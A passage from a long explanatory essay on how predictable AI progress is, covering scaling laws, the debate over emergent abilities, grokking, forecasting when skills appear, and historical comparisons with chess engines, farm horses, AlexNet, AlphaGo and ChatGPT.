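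These successes may not be typical, because companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed. Only a forecast registered in advance, like Marin's, rules out this selection. The usual formula, Hoffmann's, also does less well than the best forecasts. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on the seven largest Delphi runs. Marin's own forecast of the loss was off by 0.018 on average, while Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the smaller runs, was off by 0.149. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described Hoffmann's original data well but predicted held-out larger models less accurately as the gap in compute widened. The loss is predictable for someone who keeps the training recipe fixed and knows its quirks, but much less predictable for an outsider using the standard formula.

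### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

All these forecasts concern pre-training. Patel's objection to Amodei was that reinforcement learning had no publicly known law of this kind, but one candidate already existed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how a model's pass rate, the share of its attempts at new problems that succeed, rises during training. They fitted an S-shaped curve, written here with different letters to avoid confusion with Hoffmann's constants:

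R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^k)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems and used it to predict the model's performance up to 100,000. The results followed the curve closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

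This test is much easier than the pre-training ones. Khatri and colleagues predicted the rest of a run from its first half, whereas the GPT-4 and Delphi forecasters predicted the results of separate models trained with hundreds or thousands of times more compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) went a little further by fitting a law to models with up to 32 billion parameters and applying it to one with 72 billion. But the researchers first had to adjust two of the law's constants to fit the larger model's own results, so they couldn't have made the forecast before training it.

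The ceiling also depends on engineering details. In one of Khatri's experiments, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. The change made little difference to that model once the researchers combined it with their other improvements. Some recipes became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and some that led at low compute fell behind as compute increased. A developer can therefore forecast the performance of a stable recipe fairly well, but needs experiments to find one.

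It is hard to tell from the early part of a reinforcement learning run whether scores will reach a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared an S-curve with a straight line, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. When the researchers extended the runs to nearly twice that compute, the straight line overestimated scores by a growing margin. A straight-line forecast could therefore be badly wrong after one doubling of compute, which takes a few months at recent growth rates. The paper's forecasts were reliable for mathematics, the main subject of training, but less so for coding and planning.

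There is less evidence on longer reasoning. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on a model's output during training from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling, as their curve had predicted. However, they tested training with longer answers, and the gains from giving a finished model more time on each question could follow a different curve. As of October 2026, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) still judged that reinforcement learning lacked the guiding principles for prediction that pre-training has, and noted that earlier studies had mostly not checked their fitted laws against new results.

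### From loss to dates and skills

A scaling law applies to one method and one kind of data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted Hoffmann's formula to models trained on a different collection of web text and got 0.353 for both α and β and 1.87 for the floor. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), predictions become less certain with distance from the fitted runs, and a change of optimiser or data can also change the curve itself. Developers change both between generations of models. Even a law that fitted LSTMs well in 2016 would have been useless for forecasting the transformer's loss.

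The formula also contains no dates, so a yearly forecast requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow. With the refitted constants and the best split of compute between model size and training text, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as C^(−0.178). If compute grows 5× a year, that part falls by 25% a year; at 2.5× a year, it falls by 15%. The growth rate depends on budgets, chip supply and what investors will pay for, which small training runs can't predict. So when Amodei infers steady progress from scaling laws, he relies on a well-tested relation between compute and loss and a much less certain assumption about spending.

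A forecast of a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. For GPT-4, OpenAI also tried to predict performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Its researchers left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered their predictions before training ended. They report that the predictions were accurate for the group they show and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. They based these predictions on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, compared with at most 1/10,000 for the loss prediction. The method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve.

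Forecasts of benchmark scores generally extrapolate over a smaller range of compute than forecasts of loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) predicted accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times the training compute of those used in the fit, compared with a 300-fold gap for Delphi's loss forecast. If none of the small models has yet shown a skill, forecasters have no data points for fitting a curve.

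## Experiments and theory on abrupt gains in single skills

On many tasks an answer counts only if every step is right, so a model can improve for a long time while its score barely changes. Suppose a task has 30 steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p^30. At 90% accuracy per step it succeeds 4% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 21% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 74% of the time. Someone who looks only at completed tasks sees a nearly useless model become a fairly good one, though its accuracy per step rose by only nine percentage points.

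The same calculation can be done with loss. The loss on a step is −ln p, so the chance of getting n steps right is e^(−n × loss). Raising that chance from 10% to 90% requires a 22-fold fall in the loss per step (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9), however many steps there are. If the loss on a task falls as a power law in compute, adding steps delays the rise but doesn't make it steeper when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The many-step explanation therefore accounts well for a long flat stretch, but it accounts for a very sharp rise only if the loss on that task falls fast.

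A model can also gain a skill suddenly without a visible drop in its loss, because the loss is an average over all text. If a model suddenly learns something that lowers its loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, its average loss falls by only 0.0002, which is too little to notice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a theory in which models learn many separate skills this way. Some skills are useful more often than others, so models learn them at different times, and the many small drops add up to a smooth curve.

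Something abrupt happens inside the model in the averaging case but not in the many-step case. Researchers have argued for several years about which of these explains the jumps in published results.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected published results in which models scored no better than chance over a wide range of compute and then improved sharply. GPT-3 models began to manage three-digit addition at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On MMLU, models did no better than guessing when trained with around 10^22 FLOP or less, but clearly better with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

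One of their cases shows that experts can blame a model's design when it only needs more scale. In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the design change they had proposed. But the next smaller PaLM model had used about a tenth of that compute, a gap equal to about 17 months of growth at 5× a year, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually.

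Wei and colleagues had already noticed that scoring might partly explain the abrupt gains. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the models' loss improved while their scores stayed flat. They doubted that scoring fully explained the gains, because the same pattern appeared in classification tasks, where partial credit isn't an issue.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed most of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. They used the same formula as the 30-step example, though they acknowledged that a model's errors aren't independent. They then tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped when they required every digit to be right, but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many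 digits would have to change to correct them.

Small test sets had made the gains look more abrupt than they were. With 100 questions, an experimenter can't tell a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts from one that is never right. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest model beat chance, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size. They also deliberately created the illusion of sudden gains by applying harsh scoring rules to image networks that had never shown sudden abilities.

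They also found that just two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic tests, because the figure would be high anyway if most BIG-Bench tasks used those rules. But according to a 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the benchmark's creators had also noted that the leaps disappeared under scoring that gave partial credit.

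The jumps can still matter despite this critique. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that all-or-nothing success may be what people care about. A program with one wrong line may not run, for example, and in such cases the jump is a real threshold effect.

### Thresholds that remain under smoother scoring

The dispute mixed up three questions: whether the score jumps, whether some underlying measure improves smoothly, and whether anyone could have used that measure to predict the jump. In the arithmetic tests, the score jumped while an underlying measure improved smoothly. These tests provide little evidence about forecasting, because Schaeffer's group chose the smooth measure after others had reported the jump.

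In later experiments, even continuous measures showed a threshold on some tasks. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and another in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these four, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

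The bend at 2.2 was still there when Du and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer. It was less obvious in the Brier score, which measures squared error in the probabilities, because that score improved even before the threshold. But a model can get a Brier score of 0.75 on four-option questions by giving every option 25%, and the models did no better than that until they passed the threshold. Their earlier improvement came only from becoming less confident in bad guesses. Schaeffer's group had used the Brier score to argue that LaMDA's jumps were illusory, so that part of their case looks weaker than the part based on arithmetic.

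The threshold of 2.2 applies only to that training text and tokenizer. Nobody could have worked it out from the models above it, and knowing it doesn't help locate the next threshold.

A measure that improves smoothly can also predict the score poorly. In a second study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. On one typical benchmark, the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the right answer rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share fell to about 40% when they compared that probability with those of the other options, and fell further when they scored by accuracy.

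These benchmarks are hard to predict because whether a model gets a question right also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 1% to 3% but that of one wrong answer from 0.5% to 4%, and so miss a question the smaller model got right. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the link with compute, so the smoother scoring that Schaeffer had recommended a year earlier was not enough to make these benchmarks predictable.

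Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found another way that an overall score can hide changes in performance. They grouped questions by difficulty and found that, with scale, performance on the hard ones fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and then rose again. At first the two patterns cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions started improving again.

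Sudden gains are only one kind of irregularity. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance improved suddenly, got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated widely or had no trend. Results also depended on how the experiment was set up. On a test of common-sense questions, performance changed direction with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another that set up the models and questions differently.

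Forecasters predict a skill better from a model's loss than from its compute. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or number of training tokens, as long as they were trained on the same data. Successive generations of models seldom are.

The debate was still unsettled in November 2026. Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

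### Skills that depend on luck

Most charts of ability against scale show one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The split remained under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer.

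As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. The most common result, however, jumped from failure to success as soon as the successful group became the larger one. Someone who trained a single model at each size would probably have seen the jump and missed the gradual change behind it. The possibility of success did appear abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, but at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use.)

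Zhao and colleagues also tried this with real language models. They randomly reset one layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, 80 times for each size, and continued training on news text with some exam questions mixed in. When exam questions made up a tenth of the data, the half-billion-parameter model failed to give valid answers to MMLU questions in some runs and scored at chance or better in others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably scored at about chance or above. The larger model's advantage was mostly that it learned the format of a multiple-choice test more reliably, which is a modest skill. Resetting one layer is also only a rough stand-in for training from scratch.

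In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when skills appear during training. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved throughout training, and compared ten runs at each of five sizes. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but every model at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

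They traced the change to the attention heads. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text, and afterwards they focused on specific earlier tokens. Transferring the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy to the one before it recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence that the jump was real for these narrow skills, because the probability of a single token is about as continuous as a measure can be.

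How much luck matters probably depends on how narrow the skill is. Baherwani and colleagues mainly tested single prompts. Barez and colleagues cite another comparison of repeated runs, in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages and only some runs differed much. A company that trains one very large model can't average over seeds, so near a threshold it can at best predict the probability that the model will gain the skill, although nearly every run succeeds far above the threshold.

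### Hidden progress: parity and grokking

Researchers can study how a jump happens most closely on artificial problems whose solution they know, such as sparse parity. The input is a string of n random bits, and the correct answer depends on whether k particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The network isn't given these positions. Even if it has identified all but one of them, its accuracy is no better than chance, because the last bit can flip the answer. With 30 bits and three relevant positions, there are 4,060 possible combinations.

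Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network learn such problems abruptly after a long period with no visible improvement. Their analysis showed that training strengthens the right solution a little at a time, rather than finding it by random search, because the average training signal is slightly different for the positions that matter. This steady progress does not appear in the loss or the error rate, so someone watching only those measures would have had no warning of the jump.

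In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) saw this in small networks trained on made-up arithmetic. The networks could go from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after they had fitted the training data. The fewer training examples they had, the longer they took to generalise.

The best-understood case is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer had learned to do this. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles using the rules of trigonometry. Adding 113 corresponds to a whole number of turns, so 126 and 13 end up at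 the same point on the circle.

Once they knew the method, they could measure how much of it was in place at each earlier stage. The network uses only a few key frequencies, which set how far each number turns the angle. For one measure, they removed all the other frequencies to see how well the general method worked alone. For the other, they removed the key frequencies to see how well the network did without that method. Both measures changed continuously before accuracy on new examples jumped. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the general method was already there before the jump, which came during a final clean-up of leftover memorised answers that had interfered with it.

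Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) showed in *Omnigrok* that the delay is not a fixed property of learning. They produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where others had found it. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical findings apply to training large language models, which uses far more data and repeats it much less.

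Grokking shows that a sudden change in behaviour can have smooth internal causes, and it is often cited as evidence that jumps are predictable in principle. But Nanda's group built their measures from a fully trained network, so before the jump they would not have known which frequencies to look for. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for early warnings from inside models has this weakness, because researchers find the signal afterwards and then trace it back through copies of the model saved during training.

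### Predicting when a skill will arrive

A genuine forecast has to use only models that don't have the skill yet. Snell and colleagues attempted this with fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model some extra training on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models acquire a skill at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and the more examples they train on, the earlier the skill appears. By varying the number of examples D, the researchers could plot how the threshold loss E shifts:

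E(D) = k × (log D)^a + c

They fitted the constants k, a and c to fine-tuned versions of a small model, then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This predicts the loss at which a model will show the skill without fine-tuning. They fitted the curve to OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or near chance, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion.

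| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute | Time to grow that much at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3× | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 5 months |

By the same conversion, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores across a 1,000-fold increase in compute was equivalent to predicting more than four years ahead, but small models could already solve some of those problems. When small models can't solve any, forecasts are useful only months ahead, rather than years.

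Even these leads may be overstated. Snell's group counted a forecast as a success if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold loss. The refitted Chinchilla constants, which come from different data, imply that a model trained with 10^22 FLOP would need roughly nine times as much compute to lower its loss by 0.1. A forecast could therefore count as a success and still be off by more than its own lead, although many of the actual errors were much smaller than the limit. The group also made a forecast for a harder test, the APPS programming problems, on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored almost zero. They predicted that a model of the same kind would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction.

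Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead watched for a known building block of the skill. The skill was induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. A transformer first needs an attention head that tracks which token precedes each token. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, and registered the predictions before collecting the data. The time at which this head formed predicted the order in which the models learned induction almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977). The warning typically came 975 steps before a model learned induction, a lead of about 15% of the training run.

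Howe then looked for cases where the method would fail. In an artificial language where keeping track of the previous token is useful apart from induction, the head formed even in models that Howe had prevented from learning induction, and the warning was false in all ten runs. A stricter rule, which combined several signs of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. Choosing those signs required knowing in detail how induction works, and researchers understand only a few simple skills that well.

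Snell and Howe also both began with a skill they had already identified, so neither method can predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei's group pointed out in 2022 that developers don't explicitly train language models for most of the tasks people try on them, and that nobody knows the full range of what the models can do.

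## Case histories of sudden-looking advances

Researchers can retrain a small model hundreds of times to watch a skill appear, but the advances that startled the public each happened only once. The best way to examine such an advance is to find something that people measured both before and after it, and check whether the measurement jumped. There are enough measurements to do this for chess, but hardly any for ChatGPT.

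### Chess computers and the Elo scale

In December 2025 Andy Jones used short histories of chess computers and engines to argue for steady progress. He wrote that computer chess had improved by about 50 rating points a year for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. He concluded that progress had been steady but that computers had reached human level suddenly.

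Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, which converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Solving for d shows how far apart two players must be for a given score s:

d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A player expected to score 90% is rated 382 points above the opponent, and one expected to score 10% is rated 382 points below. Computers therefore have to gain 763 points to bring a human's expected score down from 90% to 10%. At 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years rather than ten. In ten years, a human who started as far ahead as they finished behind would fall only from 81% to 19%. Arpad Elo's original table, which assumes a slightly different curve, gives 732 points instead of 763, so the choice of curve makes little difference.

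The historical ratings support the longer figure. A Swedish association played chess programs against one another from 1984 to 2023 and published the results. The leading program's rating rose by 50 points a year from 1985 to 2020, as Jones said. The last column below shows the formula's result for a grandmaster rated 2,600.

| Year | Rating of the leading program | Grandmaster's expected score |
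|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1,631 | 99.6% |
| 1990 | 2,138 | 93% |
| 1995 | 2,306 | 84% |
| 2000 | 2,607 | 49% |
| 2005 | 2,808 | 23% |
| 2010 | 3,227 | 3% |
| 2020 | 3,573 | 0.4% |

On these figures, the grandmaster's expected score fell below 90% in 1993 and below 10% in 2008, a span of 15 years. Jones's starting date is also about seven years too late. The early and late rows are less reliable, because Elo ratings are strictly comparable only among players who meet one another, and the Swedish testers calibrated their list against humans only in 2000. But results from games against humans agree with the figures for the middle of the period. In July 2000 the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against grandmasters whose ratings averaged about 2,700.

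AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines the same list and finds no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest was equal to four years, in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points. The testers had introduced a faster computer and a much better program at about the same time, and both contributed to the rise. The top rating then hardly changed for five years.

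The long-run rate of 50 points a year therefore combines gains from faster computers and better programs. While the testers kept the same computer, the top program gained 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007 and only 16 a year from 2008 to 2016. Nearly all these programs searched through possible moves and evaluated positions with hand-written rules, and neural networks reached the top of the list only in 2020. Chess shows that a technology can improve steadily and still overtake people within a working lifetime, but it is only indirect evidence about neural networks.

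Whether progress looks sudden also depends on which humans the programs are compared with. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. In 1957 a program was rated around 800, and by 2006 the leading program was rated 2,902 and the best human 2,851. AI Impacts acknowledges that the early rating comes from a chart by Moravec that gives no sources, but an error of several years would still leave four decades.

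For the world champion alone, the change was much quicker. Garry Kasparov beat the computer Deep Thought 2–0 in 1989, beat its successor Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to an upgraded Deep Blue 3½–2½ in 1997. Several matches between champions and computers were still drawn in 2002 and 2003, and the last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005. Either side could win a game for about a decade, although newspapers treated a single match as the moment computers caught up.

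Other games took decades too. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, estimated about two decades for backgammon and saw a similar gradual climb in poker. She suggested that general AI might also take a while to go from modest competence to the level of an AI researcher. But she noted that doubling the hardware makes a chess program only 30 to 60 rating points stronger, and that methods that gained more from extra hardware could cross the range faster. A reader objected that beginners and champions differ largely in training, so the forty years chess took may be a poor guide to how long AI would take to go from ordinary to exceptional general intelligence.

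### Engines and horses

In Jones's other history, steam engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years while horses carried on as before. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

Counts from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) don't support that last figure. According to USDA's *Horses and Mules*, the number of horses and mules on American farms rose almost sixfold during the age of steam, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920. It then fell to 18.9 million in 1930, 7.6 million in 1950 and 2.9 million in 1959. The number fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, and it took the four decades from 1920 to fall by nearly 90%.

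The 1.7 million horses kept off farms in 1920 were too few to explain the gap. Even if all of them had still been alive in 1930 and none in 1950, the total would have fallen by only 63%.

The decline did speed up. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports falls of 44% from 1920 to 1940, 46% from 1940 to 1950 and 57% from 1950 to 1958. Those are average rates of about 3%, 6% and 10% a year. Jones is right that the animals' numbers began to fall long after engines began to improve, but the change was slower than he says and had no obvious break in 1930.

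Horse numbers fell earlier in the towns. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives 2.9 million horses off farms in 1900, 3.2 million in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920. The 46% fall between 1910 and 1920 came while the number on farms was still near its peak. The bulletin attributes the falling price of horses to the spread of motor vehicles.

Steam engines did not replace horses on the farm, so their efficiency is a poor measure of the pressure to replace horses. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes steam tractors that weighed over 30,000 pounds without water, sank into wet soil and could explode. A more efficient boiler would not have solved these problems. Manufacturers made fewer than 2,000 steam tractors a year in the 1890s.

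Petrol and diesel engines replaced horses one task at a time. The first commercial petrol tractors, sold in 1902, were nearly as heavy as steam tractors. By the time Ford introduced the Fordson during the First World War, tractors typically weighed between 2,000 and 6,000 pounds and cost less than $1,000. They ploughed well, and many farmers kept an extra horse or two for ploughing. But they were too low and heavy to weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so farmers still needed their other animals.

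International Harvester's Farmall, released in 1925, stood high enough to do that work. A power lift for raising implements followed in 1927, rubber tyres in 1932 and a small tractor for one-horse farms in 1934. White dates the settled design to about 1938. In a 1943 study that Csorba cites, replacing mules with a tractor cut operating costs by up to half for some tasks.

The cost of doing a given farm job would be a better measure than engine efficiency. Engines became cheaper than horses at different times for different tasks and sizes of farm, which helps explain why the decline in horses took forty years. The change also depended on a new kind of engine, so the trend in steam engine efficiency up to 1900 could not have shown when farmers would sell their horses.

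### AlexNet and the data it needed

AlexNet mainly surprised computer vision researchers. In the yearly ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if the right label was not among its five guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet won with 15.3%, while the runner-up, which used older methods, had 26.2%.

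AI Impacts found that AlexNet's improvement was not a discontinuity of more than ten years, whether it measured the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the previous year, and AlexNet cut it by another 10.5. At the previous year's rate, that was 4.4 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of 3.4 years.

This is weak evidence of continuity, because the trend is based on only two earlier competitions. If the 2011 winner had improved by less than one point, the same AlexNet result would have counted as more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The comparison with the runner-up is more informative, and shows that the older methods had stalled.

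Judging by later results, AlexNet looks like the start of a faster trend. It cut the winning error rate by 41%, and over the next three years the winners cut it by a further 38% a year on average, to 3.6% in 2015. No single year brought ten years of progress, but a forecaster with data up to 2011 would still have missed the acceleration.

Geoffrey Hinton later gave four reasons why backpropagation disappointed researchers in the 1980s and 1990s. Their labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, their computers were millions of times too slow, they chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong type of unit. The first two reasons fit a threshold effect, in which an old method begins to work once it has enough data and computing power, but fixing the other two required new ideas.

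Even the inputs did not all grow smoothly. Computing power had been rising for decades, and training AlexNet took only two graphics chips and less than a week, but the data came from a single project. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet by paying online workers to label millions of pictures, and released it in 2009, when many in the field cared more about algorithms than about data. Without ImageNet, a network like AlexNet would probably still have succeeded before long, since speech researchers were already turning to deep learning. But it would have happened at a different time, and nobody could have predicted the date from a chart of computing power.

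### AlphaGo and the price of winning

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had guessed in 2014 that such a win might take another ten years. Grace came closer in January 2015, when she published a chart of Go programs improving gradually through the human range and described them as not yet superhuman, "but getting close".

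AlphaGo was still a large advance on those programs. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against them. DeepMind rated that version at 2,890 on its own Elo scale and Crazy Stone at 1,929. A larger version that ran on many machines reached 3,140, about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone.

Whether a 1,200-point gain in Go counts as a discontinuity depends on how fast Go programs had been improving. The gain would equal 24 years of progress at 50 points a year, the rate in chess, but only six years at 200 points a year. AI Impacts' finished case studies do not include Go.

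DeepMind also published ratings for AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, which help separate the effect of hardware from that of method. With 176 graphics chips it was rated 3,140, with two chips 2,738, and with one 2,181. Two chips therefore put it some 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone, and going from two to 176 added another 400. With two chips as the baseline, extra hardware used during play explains about a third of the 176-chip version's lead over Crazy Stone. With one chip as the baseline, it explains much more.

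Most of the rest came from AlphaGo's neural networks, which suggested promising moves and evaluated positions. Training them also took a lot of compute. AlphaGo is the earliest of the very large models that Sevilla and colleagues identified. These models used 10 to 100 times as much training compute as typical systems of the time, which put them roughly one and a half to three years ahead of the main trend.

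Individuals and small teams had written most of the earlier Go programs. Google could have paid for a bigger effort sooner, but had little reason to until networks looked promising for the game. The jump in spending and the new method came at the same time, so the published results cannot show how well either would have done without the other. They do show that a steady trend can break when a rich company takes an interest in a problem it had left to hobbyists and academics.

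### ChatGPT and what the public had not seen

ChatGPT is the clearest case of a public surprise without a matching jump in the technology. GPT-3 could already write essays, translate and answer questions in 2020, although users often had to phrase a request as the start of a text for it to continue. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, models it had trained further on human ratings to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

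The model behind ChatGPT finished its main training in early 2022, and programmers could pay to use closely related models before ChatGPT's release. Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, but kept it from the general public. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that standard benchmarks showed no great difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models.

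The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made a large language model easier to use and available to more people. ChatGPT was free, worked in an ordinary web page and kept track of the conversation. The number of users jumped, whether or not the underlying models had improved suddenly. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

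This fits the idea of a threshold only loosely, because nobody has said where the threshold was. Nobody tested whether a free chat window attached to the GPT-3 of 2020 would have failed because its answers were too erratic, or would have caused the same excitement two years earlier. OpenAI's staff did not expect the response, so even people with full knowledge of the models could not predict from them when it would come.

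The surprise over ChatGPT then drew more money and effort into AI. Microsoft announced a new investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI in January 2023, Google rushed to release a rival, and sales of AI chips soared. Yet the growth rate of training compute for the leading language models shows no obvious change at ChatGPT's release. The new money may have done more to sustain that growth than to speed it up.

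### How often technologies jump

AI is only a small part of the historical record of technological progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. The search found ten events that each produced a clear jump worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

| Event | Measure | Size in years of earlier progress |
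|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military crossing | 351 |
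| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military crossing | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | warmest superconductor | 140 |

Because the researchers gathered suspected jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, their counts are roughly an upper limit for technology in general. Of the 38 trends in the main database, 12 contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. Such jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend, so even among likely candidates most progress came in other ways.

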